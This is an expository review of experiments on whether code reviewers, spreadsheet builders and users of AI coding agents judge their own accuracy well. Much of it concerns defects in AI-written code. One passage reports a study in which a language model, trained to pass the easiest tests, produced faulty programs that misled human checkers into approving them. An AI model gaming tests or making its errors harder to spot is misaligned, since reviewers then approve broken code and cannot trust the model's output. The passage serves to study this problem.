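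Researchers can separate skill from luck by measuring skill on one task and self-assessment on another. Jørgensen, Bergersen and Liestøl did this with 104 professional developers in Poland and Ukraine in *Relations between effort estimates, skill indicators, and measured programming skill*. The developers estimated how long nine programming tasks would take them, then carried out the five smallest as a test of skill. When the researchers analysed the estimates for one of these small tasks, they left that task out of the skill score.

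On the four large tasks, the least skilled quarter looked overconfident. They estimated an average of 43 hours per task, while the most skilled quarter estimated 66. For one task, a web system for information about scientific articles, the least skilled quarter expected to need 40 hours. Six companies had earlier built the same system in 29 to 527 hours, with a median of 215. The developers in the experiment never carried out the large tasks, so nobody knows how long they would have taken.

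On the small tasks, the result was the opposite. Nearly everyone overestimated the time they would need, and the least skilled developers were the most pessimistic. One task was to extend a program for a coffee machine, which 96% of the developers managed. The least skilled quarter overestimated the time by a median of 464 minutes, and the most skilled by 48. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that the less skilled developers did not realise how simple the task was. If so, their main problem was judging difficulty badly, which can make people too optimistic about hard work and too pessimistic about easy work.

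The developers also had some idea of their general ability. On a scale from 1 to 5, the most skilled quarter rated their programming at 4.0 on average and the least skilled quarter at 3.3. But the correlation between self-rating and measured skill was only 0.29. A client who always chose the developer with the higher self-rating from a pair would have picked the more skilled one 65% of the time.

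These results concern working time and general skill, so they can only suggest what happens when people look for bugs. At Bosch, engineers who had more experience with the programming language or type of software did not give significantly more accurate estimates, but this doesn't settle the question because experience is a poor measure of the ability to find defects. To settle it, researchers would have to measure reviewers' detection rates on one set of programs, then compare their self-estimates with their results on another set.

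### What might explain the differences

The use of different statistics does not fully explain why the NASA and Bosch results differ. A programmer with the average figures from NASA, who found 50% of the defects and claimed to have found 75%, would have a relative error of about −34%, while the median at Bosch was zero. None of the experiments varied the conditions that might explain this difference, so any explanation is an inference.

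The most plausible explanation is that all the Bosch engineers read code, while two thirds of the NASA sessions were tests. Code readers gave the best estimates at NASA, and the students' replication is consistent with that. Only 3 of the 14 students who named code reading as their best technique were wrong, compared with 16 of the 23 who named a kind of testing. But in the original experiment, about half of each group were wrong.

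The Bosch checklist may also have helped readers estimate the share of defects they had found. A reader who can't answer several of the 27 questions has a reason to lower their estimate. But a checklist could equally make people overconfident, if they assume that answering every question means they have found every defect. Everyone at Bosch used the checklist, so the experiment can't show which effect is stronger.

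Professional experience alone does not seem to make reviewers' estimates accurate, since the NASA programmers had worked for ten years on average and still overestimated the share of defects they had found. Familiarity with the particular kind of code may matter more. The Bosch engineers read modules from their own company's products, and the one with the least accurate estimate usually wrote software for a different platform. However, that is only one person, and they greatly underestimated their share.

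The wording of the question probably matters as well. The engineers and the NASA programmers judged one piece of work they had just finished, while the students had to compare three sessions spread over two weeks. Some students may have thought the question was about how well they had followed the instructions.

Feedback cannot explain why some groups did better, because none of them learned the true number of defects before giving their estimates. A lack of feedback might still explain why the errors were so large. A reviewer at work who thinks they have found 75% of the defects rarely learns the real figure. The bugs they missed may appear months later, when someone else has to fix them, and some are never found.

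## Does feeling sure of a verdict mean that it is right?

Reviewers who accurately estimate how well they did on a whole review cannot tell from that estimate alone which parts of the code to read again. To judge that, they need to feel less sure of their wrong verdicts than of their right ones. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues tested this with 86 Python programmers, who were about as confident when wrong as when right.

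### Assertions instead of programs

The programmers described in the first section judged assertions about 26 HumanEval functions. Each function had one correct assertion and one faulty one, both written by OpenAI models for an earlier study. An assertion is faulty if it raises an error for at least one permitted input even though the function's result is right, and correct if it never does this.

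Each participant received ten items, with a balanced mix of correct and faulty assertions. Each item showed a function, a description of what it should do, an assertion and usually a comment explaining the assertion in English. Participants decided whether the assertion was correct, rated how fully it captured what the function does, and gave their confidence from 0 to 5. Two thirds of the participants were professional developers. The researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check and any answer given in less than 20 seconds, which left about 720 verdicts.

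Because participants had to assume that the function was right, they were not looking for bugs in it. Judging an assertion is similar to reviewing code, since an assertion is also code that may not do what its reader expects. But people judging an assertion can compare it with a working function, which reviewers of new code do not have. People who approve a faulty assertion may also discover their mistake later, because they will eventually see an error message about code that works, whereas a reviewer who approves a buggy function lets the bug through.

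### Equally sure when right and when wrong

Participants recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the faulty ones (odds ratio 2.94). Their average confidence was between 3.98 and 4.14 whether the assertion was correct or faulty and whether their verdict was right or wrong. The differences in confidence were not significant, even after the analysis allowed for some people generally giving higher ratings than others.

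Kaufman and colleagues call the programmers overconfident. This is plausible, since they were right only about 61% of the time, but ratings on such a scale can't prove it. The ratings give clearer evidence about discrimination. Like Anna in the first section, the programmers gave no sign of which verdicts to check again.

Some of this is unsurprising, because the participants did little better than guessing. But people who knew they were guessing would be unlikely to rate their confidence at 4 out of 5.

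Participants spent an average of 123 seconds on the faulty assertions they caught and 97 seconds on those they accepted. With correct assertions, they took about the same time whether they were right (103 seconds) or wrong (108 seconds). Reading for longer may help people find errors, or people may take longer because they have noticed something odd and want to make sure. Either way, a manager could not use the time to pick out bad approvals, because participants spent almost as long on the faulty assertions they accepted (97 seconds) as on the correct ones they accepted (103 seconds).

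The researchers found no evidence that experience with programming in general, Python, writing assertions or using AI models predicted accuracy. This agrees with the experiments on Java code, where years of experience also mattered little.

The researchers did not expect these results. They had designed the experiment to study comments, and had publicly registered only their hypotheses about comments in advance. They noticed the difference between correct and faulty assertions in an early look at the data, then investigated it further. Their analyses of that difference, of the features of the assertions and of people's reasoning are therefore exploratory. The difference is probably too large to be due to chance, but the smaller exploratory findings need confirmation.

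### A faulty assertion that nearly everyone accepted

One of the 26 functions was the one from the first section, which returns the shared elements of two lists in sorted order and without repeats. This time the function worked. If we call the lists `a` and `b`, the faulty assertion says:

```python
assert result == sorted([x for x in a
                         if x in b and result.count(x) == 1])
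```

Each requirement again seems to have its own piece of code. The assertion takes the elements of `a` that are also in `b`, includes a condition that something occurs only once, and sorts what remains. But the condition counts an element's occurrences in the result, not in `a`, where the repeats are.

Suppose `a` is [1, 1, 2] and `b` is [1, 4]. The function correctly returns [1], but the assertion raises an error. The assertion keeps both 1s from `a`, because 1 is in `b` and occurs once in the result, and drops the 2. It then compares [1] with [1, 1] and finds that they differ.

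Participants could not have found the problem by trying the two examples in the function's description, because the assertion holds for both. In one example, the number 5 occurs twice in the second list, where repeats don't make the assertion fail. Swapping the two lists would have exposed the fault, because the assertion would then have compared [1, 5, 653] with [1, 5, 5, 653].

The correct assertion checks that every element of the result is in both lists, and that sorting the result and removing repeats would not change it. About 92% of the participants who saw this version judged it correctly, but only 10% of those who saw the faulty version did. No other function had such a large difference. Each assertion received only about 14 verdicts (about 720 across 52 assertions), so these percentages probably represent 12 of 13 people and 1 of 10.

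An assertion can also be correct and still miss a serious bug. The correct assertion here would raise no error if the function always returned an empty list. Participants tended to rate assertions that detect more bugs as more complete, but the correlation was only 0.18. They also rated correct assertions as more complete than faulty ones (2.66 versus 2.35 on average), perhaps only because people who had noticed a fault rated the assertion lower on everything.

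### Low ability or a tendency to approve?

The difference between 73.9% and 49.0% could come from a tendency to approve. Signal detection theory, the source of the measure d′ from the first section, separates this tendency from ability. It assumes that each item gives the reviewer a stronger or weaker impression that something is wrong, and that the reviewer rejects the item when the impression passes some threshold. While d′ measures how different the impressions from faulty and correct items are, a second number, c, describes the threshold:

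c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

If c is zero, the reviewer is as likely to accept a faulty item as to reject a correct one. A positive c means that the reviewer is biased towards judging items correct.

The participants' detection rate of 49.0% and false alarm rate of 26.1% correspond to z-scores of −0.03 and −0.64. So c is about 0.33, and d′ is about 0.6, as in the first section. A reviewer with the same d′ and no leaning would judge 62% of the faulty assertions and 62% of the correct ones correctly. The leaning explains why participants did better on correct assertions, but removing it would hardly improve their overall accuracy of 61%. Their main problem was that they had trouble telling correct assertions from faulty ones.

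These figures pool all the people and all the functions, which can be misleading. For example, two reviewers might both have a d′ of 2, but one rejects functions more readily than the other. The first catches 98% of the faulty functions and wrongly rejects 50% of the correct ones, while the second catches 50% and wrongly rejects 2%. Pooling their rates gives a d′ of only 1.3.

Kaufman and colleagues published separate rates for five functions, from which d′ and c follow.

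| Function | Faulty assertion rejected | Correct assertion rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| common | 10% | 8% | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| has_close_elements | 18% | 23% | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| choose_num | 60% | 39% | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| any_int | 75% | 18% | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| match_parens | 82% | 82% | 0.0 | −0.9 |
| All 26 functions | 49% | 26% | 0.6 | 0.3 |

People accepted nearly everything for "common" and rejected nearly everything for "match_parens", including the correct assertion, so they could not tell the two versions apart in either case. The researchers suggest that people may be biased towards accepting what an AI system has written, but a general bias should also have made them accept the assertions about "match_parens". It seems more likely that people responded to how each assertion looked. These five functions are not typical, because the researchers chose the three with the largest differences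 between the two versions and the two with the smallest. Each assertion also received few verdicts, so some of the extreme rates are probably due to chance.

To test for a bias towards AI, researchers would need to tell some participants that a person had written the same assertions. *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025) proposes a similar experiment with blocks of code. It also distinguishes overconfidence in the AI model from overconfidence in one's own ability to find errors. A programmer who gives a 4 after approving an assertion may trust the model, their own reading or both, and researchers cannot tell which from a single rating.

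### Comments that made people surer

The researchers had predicted that comments would help people judge the assertions, depending on how good the comments were. They compared having no comment with four types of comment. An exact comment has the same meaning as the assertion. An over-specified comment adds a requirement that the assertion does not check, and an under-specified comment leaves out one that the assertion does check. An incorrect comment does both. For example, the under-specified comment for the correct assertion about shared elements covered sorting and membership in both lists, but not the absence of repeats.

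Comments did not significantly improve accuracy, and even exact ones brought no clear benefit, although participants spent longer on items with comments. They averaged 105 to 115 seconds on these items, depending on the type of comment, and 94 seconds on items without one.

Vague (under-specified) comments seem to have done some harm. They made participants less accurate than exact comments did, with an odds ratio of 0.58, or roughly a fall from 67% to 54%. Compared with no comment, average confidence was higher with vague comments (4.25 versus 3.99) and accuracy was lower (54.3% versus 62.7%), though the researchers describe that difference in accuracy only as anecdotal.

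The fall in accuracy is also weak evidence. Chance alone would produce a difference that large in about 4% of comparisons, and the researchers did not correct for the ten comparisons that five conditions allow. The rise in confidence is more convincing, because chance would produce one that large in only 0.5% of comparisons, but the rise was only a quarter of a point.

A vague comment may be misleading because nothing in it is false. A reader who compares an incorrect comment with the assertion can notice that they disagree, but everything in a vague comment matches some part of the assertion. The requirement it leaves out may be the one the assertion gets wrong, and a reader who judges the comment instead of the code would then approve the assertion.

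Reviewers may also be more confident when they feel that they understand the code. *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* describes "ease-of-processing judgments", in which reviewers conclude that they probably understand a change because it feels easy. A short, vague comment could make a change feel easier. However, nobody asked the participants how easy the items felt, and they did not work faster with vague comments than without any.

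### How people reached their verdicts

To find out why people missed so many faults, the researchers asked another ten programmers to think aloud while judging assertions about the five functions in the table. Each programmer saw three faulty assertions and two correct ones, all with exact comments. The researchers identified five ways of reaching a verdict:

- comparing the parts of the assertion with the parts of the description or function
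- tracing step by step what the assertion does
- trying an example that the assertion should pass
- looking for a counterexample, where the assertion fails although the function is right
- relying on intuition

Most people began with the description or comment and then checked the code against it. Comparing the two part by part works well when the assertion is missing something. One participant quickly noticed that the faulty assertion about "any_int" never checked whether the numbers were integers, and three quarters of the people in the main experiment also caught this fault. The method fails for "common", where every part seems to be present but one of them counts in the wrong list. There is a similar problem in the faulty assertion about "has_close_elements", a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given distance. To avoid comparing a number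 with itself, the assertion skips pairs with equal values, so it also skips separate entries with the same value.

A counterexample would expose either fault, but people mostly looked for one after they had become suspicious. They used counterexamples in 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion to be faulty, and in 14 of those 18 they did so to confirm an existing impression. If an assertion looked right, they had no reason to look for a counterexample. This could explain both results of the main experiment. People who suspected a fault would have needed more time to confirm it, and people who had matched every part of a faulty assertion to the description would have felt as sure as they would about a correct one.

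The assertion's length or overall complexity seems to matter less. Faulty assertions were slightly more complex on one measure, but this difference did not explain why people missed the faults. People did better with assertions that checked a value's type or compared numbers, and perhaps worse with "if this, then that" conditions. The researchers tested many features, so some of these patterns may be due to chance.

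Verdicts that involved intuition were wrong in 7 of 12 cases, compared with 4 of the other 38. One participant accepted an assertion with the words "maybe I'm missing some subtle detail, but it sounds correct". Asking reviewers how they reached a verdict might therefore reveal more about whether it is right than asking how sure they are. But people may use intuition when an item is hard, in which case the difficulty would be the real cause of the errors.

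The ten programmers did better than the people in the main experiment. If every response ended in a verdict, the published counts imply that the ten caught 24 of the 30 faulty assertions and wrongly rejected 5 of the 20 correct ones. In the main experiment, people caught an average of 49% of the same faulty assertions and rejected 34% of the correct ones. Explaining each step to a researcher may have made the ten more careful. They may also have been better programmers, since nine of them had more than five years of experience, and the exact comments may have helped. People weren't randomly assigned to think aloud or work silently, so we can't tell which of these mattered.

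### Finding bugs in benchmark programs

Two experiments resemble code review more closely, because participants judged whole programs from benchmarks and rated their own success. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) used problems from MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks for beginners. The 15 participants were engineers, researchers and doctoral students. For each of three problems, they saw up to five suggested solutions, only one of which was correct. They had 15 minutes to pick it and could run the code.

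Each participant solved one problem without help and two with help from an AI assistant that first asked about test cases. One version showed an input and an output and asked whether the output was right, while the other showed only the input and asked for the output. The assistant then removed any suggestions that contradicted the participant's answers.

| Help | Correct answers | Self-rated success (0 to 20) |
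|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 13.5 |
| Judge a given output | 84% | 15.9 |
| Supply the output | 64% | 15.9 |

Accuracy more than doubled with the first kind of help, but self-rated success rose by only 2.4 points, which was not significant. Self-rated success was the same for both kinds of help, although accuracy differed by 20 percentage points. With 15 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate change in confidence, and the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of help may be due to chance. Still, the people without help seem to have been too optimistic, since they rated their success well above the middle of the scale but were wrong more often than right.

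Some people's reasons for confidence turned out to be poor. Two people tested the suggestions for one problem, but none of their tests exposed the bug in the suggestion they chose. On another problem, two people ran only the suggestions that already looked right to them.

When Fakhoury and colleagues showed participants that the smallest number missing from [1, 2, 4, 6], counting from 0, is 0, all of them agreed. Half of those who had to supply the answer themselves said 3. People who can confirm a correct answer may not be able to produce it, so a reviewer's agreement with correct code is little evidence that they would notice an error.

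*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the other experiment, in which ten paid students of computing or electronics judged solutions to harder problems from the APPS benchmark. The students had up to ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own inputs. They rated their confidence that the program was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and the researchers counted anything above 50% as approval.

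The programs came from two versions of a small language model. The researchers had trained the second version further, rewarding it whenever a program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. They chose this reward because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. The training hardly made the programs more correct, but it made their errors harder to find. On problems that both versions got wrong, the students approved 29.6% of the first version's programs and 47.9% of the second's. The second version's faulty programs were harder to read, so the students had to rely more on their own tests, which those programs often passed. The students put at least as much effort into checking the second version's programs, spending an average of 558 seconds on each, compared with 540 for the first, and writing slightly more tests.

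Students gave most of the additional wrong approvals with 75% confidence, not 100%. Wen and colleagues warn against treating these figures as true probabilities, because the payments discouraged students from answering 50%. The payments also encouraged students to claim complete certainty. A correct verdict earned $9 at full confidence and $4 at 75%, while a wrong one earned $1 at full confidence and $2 at 75%. Even a student who was guessing would earn $5 on average by claiming certainty, compared with $3 by answering 75% and $2 by answering 50%. Students who answered 75% could therefore expect to earn less, which suggests that their doubts were real. Wen and colleagues suspect that the students knew how hard the problems were. But the published breakdown of confidence covers only the faulty programs, so it does not show whether students were surer when they were right.

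A third experiment, reported in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023), used two tasks that did not come from a benchmark. In it, 17 programmers chose among AI suggestions, and 8 of them could see the values inside the program as it ran. In one task, the program had to find the most common pair of neighbouring letters and settle ties alphabetically. Three people, all from the group that could not see these values, submitted a program that settled ties wrongly and did not realise it. One of them never ran the code. Another trusted a comment saying that the code settled ties alphabetically, which it did not.

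The group without the display typically "strongly agreed" that their solution was correct for the inputs they had seen, while the other group "agreed". The difference was not significant, and group medians do not show how confident the three people who made the mistake were. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also mentions an experiment in which a coding agent did the work and people were confident while missing silent defects.

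Agreement between reviewers may be no better a guide to accuracy than confidence. In *SCCGBench* (2026), two people judged by eye whether AI-written code for calling web services would run. They agreed closely with each other, but only 55% of their verdicts matched what happened when the code was run. Corrected for chance, the agreement between verdicts and results was 0.05 out of 1. Both people tended to be too optimistic because they relied on the same superficial signs, so consulting each other would probably have made them more confident but not more accurate.

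## Are people worse at finding errors in their own work?

Most participants in the experiments so far judged code that other people or AI systems had written. At work, the first person to check a program is usually its author. In his 1979 textbook *The Art of Software Testing*, Glenford Myers advised programmers to avoid testing their own programs. University of Auckland's *Myers' testing principles* (2015), a set of lecture slides, quotes his reasons. A programmer who has misunderstood what the program should do will probably carry the same misunderstanding into the tests. Myers also thought most programmers could not bring themselves to try to make their own work fail.

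The argument about misunderstandings applies to reading as well as testing. Suppose someone has to calculate a company's yearly profit and overlooks the words "per month" after a rent of $3,000. They enter $3,000 for the year instead of $36,000. When they check their work, they see the number they expect and move on. A colleague who reads the original instructions has a better chance of noticing the mistake.

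On the other hand, the author knows what each line was meant to do, while an outsider may have to guess whether an odd line is deliberate. Even Myers accepted that the original programmer is more efficient at fixing a bug. Kaner (2004), in *Software Testing as a Social Science*, calls it a myth that programmers can't find their own bugs. He cites an estimate that they make 150 bugs per 100 lines and that delivered software contains 0.5 to 5, so at least 96.7% are removed before delivery. A count of more than one bug per line must include a lot of typing errors, and Kaner gives compilers and other tools part of the credit. He thinks testers are looking for the bugs left in programmers' blind spots.

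Myers and Kaner may both be right, about different kinds of errors. Knowing what the code was meant to do helps its author find places where they typed something else, but not places where the intention itself was wrong.

### How sure people are of what they have just built

The rent example comes from Panko's first experiment, in which 80 students of management information systems built a spreadsheet with a two-year income statement for a company that sells slow cookers to restaurants. They worked from a short text that gave the prices, sales, wages and other costs. Thirty-five students worked alone and 45 worked in groups of three, with one computer per group. Afterwards, all of them estimated the probability that they or their group had made an error.

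People working alone estimated an 18% chance, on average, that they had made an error, and at least half of them estimated 10% or less, but 86% had made one. Group members estimated 13% on average, and 27% of the groups had made an error.

To test whether these gaps could be due to chance, Panko calculated a 95% confidence interval for each average estimate, a range that allows for chance in which students took part. Both actual error rates fell outside these ranges. But the test treats the actual rates as exact, although they are subject to chance too. This hardly matters for students working alone, because 30 wrong spreadsheets out of 35 is compatible with a long-run error rate of roughly 70% to 95%, far above their estimate of 18%. There were only 15 group spreadsheets, and 4 were wrong, which is compatible with a rate of about 10% to 50%. The groups' estimate of 13% falls within that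 range, so they may not have been overconfident.

The students also estimated how many of the others had made errors.

| Whose spreadsheets | Estimate by those working alone | Estimate by those in groups | Actual share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | 18% | 13% | 86% alone, 27% in groups |
| Other people working alone | 22% | 33% | 86% |
| Groups (for group members, other groups) | 10% | 21% | 27% |

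Students working alone thought they had done slightly better than others in the same position, as people often do, but the difference was only 4 percentage points. They underestimated the others' error rate by 64 points. They mainly overestimated how easy the task was for everyone, so a special blindness to their own errors can't explain much of the result. In the second experiment, on warnings, students thought others were less likely than themselves to have made an error.

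The groups' estimates were off by 14 points, compared with 68 for the individuals. The groups were slightly more confident than the individuals, and their estimates were closer only because they made far fewer errors. Working in a group made the task easier, and Panko connects the result with the "hard-easy effect", a common finding that confidence falls only slightly as a task gets harder and accuracy drops.

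The groups' success is indirect evidence that it helps to have a second person check. If each group had got the spreadsheet right whenever at least one member would have done so alone, about 64% of the groups would have failed (0.86 × 0.86 × 0.86), but only 27% did. Members probably caught different mistakes in each other's work. However, someone who watches a colleague type a formula is not an independent reviewer, and the groups may have done better only because they worked more slowly.

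People stayed confident in their own work after learning how common errors were. Panko showed one class the results and asked those who had worked alone whether they thought they were among the few who had got it right. Well over half raised their hands.

Experienced people can be overconfident too. In an earlier study that Panko describes, Brown and Gould (1987) had nine very experienced spreadsheet developers build three spreadsheets each. Of the 27 spreadsheets, 63% contained errors, and every developer made at least one error. These developers, mentioned in the first section, called themselves "quite confident".

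Panko suggests that part of the overconfidence may come from misunderstanding probability. Someone who gets each formula right 95% of the time will make at least one mistake in 87% of spreadsheets with 40 formulas. Each formula is probably right, so the author may conclude that the whole spreadsheet is too. The same reasoning would mislead a programmer who checks a long function line by line.

These people built spreadsheets, not programs, and judged their work after building it, without a separate review. The results therefore don't show how many of their errors they would have found by reading everything again. The students also answered a different question from the engineers at Bosch. An engineer who claims to have found 75% of the defects accepts that some remain, while most of the students thought they had probably made no error at all. So these experiments can't show that authors judge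 their own performance less accurately than outside readers judge theirs.

### Developers who review their own code

The Personal Software Process (PSP), a method devised by Watts Humphrey, provides more direct evidence on code. Developers using PSP design a program, write it, and read their own code with a checklist before they compile it (translate it into a form the computer can run) and test it. They log every defect, along with the stages at which they made and removed it.

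In *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost*, Vallespir and Nichols (2016) analysed the logs of 92 engineers from Personal Software Process (PSP) courses. They used the last three programs each engineer wrote, all small enough to finish in an afternoon. On average, the engineers' own code reviews caught 62% of the recorded mistakes they had made while coding. Compiling revealed another 17% and testing the remaining 21%.

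The true share must be lower, since testing also misses some defects. Vallespir and Nichols assume that testing catches half of the defects that reach it, which reduces the 62% to 51%. If testing caught only 30%, a figure they cite from data on other software, the reviews would have found about 41% of all defects.

Even 41% is higher than the median of 30% in Wagner's survey of inspections, but the figures are not comparable. PSP developers read their code before compiling it, so the errors they find include typing errors that the compiler would have reported anyway. The Bosch researchers left out such errors. A log also contains only the mistakes that its author eventually recognised, so it omits any misunderstanding of the task that neither the review nor the tests revealed. Myers expected authors to miss errors of this kind.

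One comparison in the data may reflect this kind of blindness. With the same assumption about testing, the engineers' code reviews found 51% of the coding mistakes but only 14% of the design mistakes still present, meaning errors in the plan the engineer made before writing the code. Someone who believes in a faulty plan will be satisfied when the code follows it. But these design mistakes had already survived a review of the design and the writing of the code, so they were probably harder than average for anyone to find.

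Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of PSP data, covering 371 and 246 programs. In their code reviews, developers who read at most 200 lines an hour found more than half of the defects. Reading speed still mattered after the researchers allowed for differences in ability. But the developers who read slowly may also have been more careful in other ways, as may the reviewers who took longer in the experiments on Java code.

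Methods & Tools' *Personal Quality Management* argues that engineers can review their own code if they do it properly, and that the PSP disproves the popular belief that they can't. The PSP data do disprove that extreme belief, but they don't show whether a colleague would have found more errors in the same programs.

It may be worth having authors review their code first, even if a colleague would find more defects. In Vallespir and Nichols's data, code review took about 28 minutes per defect removed, compared with 39 for testing. The comparison is rough because the defects that reached testing were different and perhaps harder. The PSP tradition does not rely on authors alone. O'Reilly's *Software Inspections*, an appendix to a textbook on a version of the process for teams, describes inspection by two or more other engineers as a complement to personal reviews.

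A few older experiments looked at how people handled both their own programs and other people's. Students who knew LISP reasonably well used different strategies to search for a bug depending on whether they or another student had written the program. The hard part was finding the faulty line, which they could usually then correct. Their strategy affected which lines they looked at but had little effect on whether they judged a line correctly. If the same is true of code review, people may miss errors in their own code because they don't look closely at the parts they think they know. But reviewers, unlike people who are debugging, have to suspect an error without already knowing that there is one.

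No study appears to have asked both authors and outsiders to review the same code and then estimate what share of the defects they found. So nobody knows whether authors estimate their share less accurately than outsiders do.

### Proofreading one's own text

Myers supported his advice with the common belief that writers should not proofread their own work. Psychologists have tested that belief, with mixed results.

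In one experiment, students spent half an hour writing an essay on student life. Twenty minutes later, they searched essays for errors such as "student like" instead of "student life". They found fewer errors in their own essays than in unfamiliar essays by others. But they found more errors in someone else's essay if they had first read a correct copy of it. Some familiarity seems to help, perhaps because readers know what the text should say, but too much seems to make them see what they expect. After a second experiment, with a two-week gap between writing and proofreading, the researchers concluded that the problem was probably extreme familiarity rather than authorship itself.

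Later experiments provide weaker support. The first of two studies that tracked readers' eye movements found no disadvantage for authors. In the second, the researchers had people study their own text to make them overfamiliar with it, but the disadvantage was still small and not statistically significant. In another experiment, people either typed out a passage or wrote an essay based on its content before proofreading it. Both groups became faster at proofreading, but only those who had typed out the passage became more accurate.

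These experiments do not test the more important half of Myers's argument. In the study of student essays, the researchers had apparently added the errors themselves, since some participants had first read an error-free copy. The students therefore had not made these mistakes and had no misunderstanding to repeat. The closest equivalent in code is a line that uses a valid variable name, but not the one the programmer meant. In the eye-tracking studies, readers missed wrong words more often than misspelled ones, which suggests that such errors are relatively hard to see. Compilers usually miss them too, though they catch many misspelled names.

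If familiarity is the problem, waiting should help. Vallespir and Nichols recommend a break of between an hour and a day before reviewing one's own code. Developers may see what they expect if they start too soon, or forget what they meant if they wait too long. The advice is plausible, but their data do not test it. A break is also unlikely to help someone who misread the instructions, unless they reread them.

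### People who asked an AI to write the code

Someone who has an AI system write a program is somewhere between its author and an independent reader. They have not spent hours with the code, so familiarity is less likely to make them overlook a slip. But they also do not know why each line is there, and may have to work this out as any outsider would.

When someone asks an AI to write a program, any misunderstanding in the request can carry over into the code. For example, if they ask for an income statement and mistakenly give the rent as $3,000 a year, the AI will probably write a program that uses that figure. They then check the program, find that it does what they asked for and approve it.

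The same misunderstanding can affect the tests. In the experiment by Fakhoury and colleagues, the AI assistant used participants' answers about test cases to narrow down its suggestions. A wrong answer could make it discard the correct program and keep a faulty one that matched that answer.

How much these people resemble authors probably depends on how they used the AI. A developer who chose the method, rejected several versions and edited the last one knows much of what an author would know, and may be as reluctant to find fault. One who typed a single sentence and received 500 lines is closer to an outside reader, but knows what they wanted and may be in a hurry to use the code. No experiment seems to have compared either kind of user with a colleague who had no part in the request.

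A colleague who checks the code against the prompt is only partly independent, because the prompt may already contain the mistake. For example, if a rent is wrong by a factor of twelve because the source document gave it per month, the colleague would need to see that document to catch the error.

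## What happens when a coding agent wrote the program?

A coding agent edits the program directly, so the person who asked for a change may not see the code until it is finished. They then have to decide whether to accept it. Dissanayake and colleagues tested how well people make this decision when some of the code has silent defects.

### Six tasks with an agent

The 36 participants were 19 to 35 years old and knew at least basic Python. Each completed six tasks of the kind a gym's software might need, such as adding up members' charges. For each task, they asked the agent for a function, and it wrote the code straight into their file. They could then read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. The function had to pass some automatic checks before they could submit it. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality, so a pass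 did not guarantee that the function met every requirement.

The tasks came in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent delivered one correct function, one with a silent defect that passed the checks, and one with an obvious defect that failed them. Some of the obviously defective functions returned nothing, and a comment with the failed check pointed out the problem. The order varied between participants. After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how sure they were that their solution met all the requirements and how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work.

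Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). The last column of the table averages the ratings of everyone who received the defect, whether or not they fixed it.

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges classes when one starts as the other ends | 1 of 12 | 4.1 |
| List who attended each class | Leaves members out of every class after their first | 3 of 12 | 4.1 |
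| Report each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading in the list, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.0 |
| Put a waiting list in order | Keeps a member's first request in the list, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.3 |
| Merge tags that differ only in capital letters | Separates them again when sorting | 6 of 12 | 3.8 |
| Add up each member's charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.5 |

The hardest defect was a `<=` that should have been a `<`. The function was supposed to merge two class times only if the second class started before the first ended, but it also merged them if the second started just as the first ended. A class from 9 to 10 and another from 10 to 11 therefore became one class. A common programming exercise does count time slots that touch as overlapping, so some participants may have seen the `<=` and thought it was right.

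Participants who rated themselves as beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, compared with 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones. The exact percentages are unreliable because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, with two silent defects each. The trend is probably real, although years of experience hardly mattered in the Java experiments. Most people in those experiments were already working developers, while the beginners here could only read and write simple scripts. People who often gave work to AI agents did no better than people who rarely did.

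### The billing task

In the billing task, the function had to add up a member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's version ignored both refunds and cancelled charges. The code below is a simplified illustration of the same defect, not the code from the experiment.

```python
def totals(records):
    result = {}
    for member, kind, amount in records:
        if kind == "approved":
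            result[member] = result.get(member, 0) + amount
        elif kind in ("refunded", "cancelled"):
            continue    # leave these out of the total
    return result
```

The code has a line that deals with refunds, so a reader who checks only for such a line could miss the defect. A test could miss it too, depending on what the test contains.

| Records for one member | Correct total | Total returned |
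|---|---|---|
| $50 approved | $50 | $50 |
| $50 approved, $30 cancelled | $50 | $50 |
| $50 approved, $50 refunded | $0 | $50 |

Rerunning the example from the task description or asking the agent to check its work might not have exposed the defect. Testing a cancelled charge is more careful because it checks one of the requirements, but it misses the defect because the function handles cancellations correctly. Testing a refund does expose the defect, though the participant still has to notice that the total should be zero, correct the code and run it again. Someone could also find the defect by reading the code and asking what a refund should do to the total.

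Nine of the 12 participants who received this defect fixed it, perhaps because everyone knows that a refund reduces a bill.

### Where the checking broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues worked out how far participants got in each of the 71 tasks from their messages to the agent, test runs and edits.

| What the participant did | Tasks | Defect fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 | No |
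| Checked more, but only in a general way | 23 | No |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 | No |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 | No |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it successfully | 4 | No |
| Recognised the defect through a specific test or question and fixed it | 26 | Yes |
| Fixed the defect by reading and editing the code | 2 | Yes |

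In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than the experiment required, so they rarely just accepted the code after a pass. But in 23 tasks their extra work was too general to help, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to "check" the code without saying what to look for. These 23 tasks and the six where participants did nothing extra account for 29 of the 43 missed defects. When participants had produced evidence of the defect, they usually recognised it (30 of 35) and then fixed it (26 of 30).

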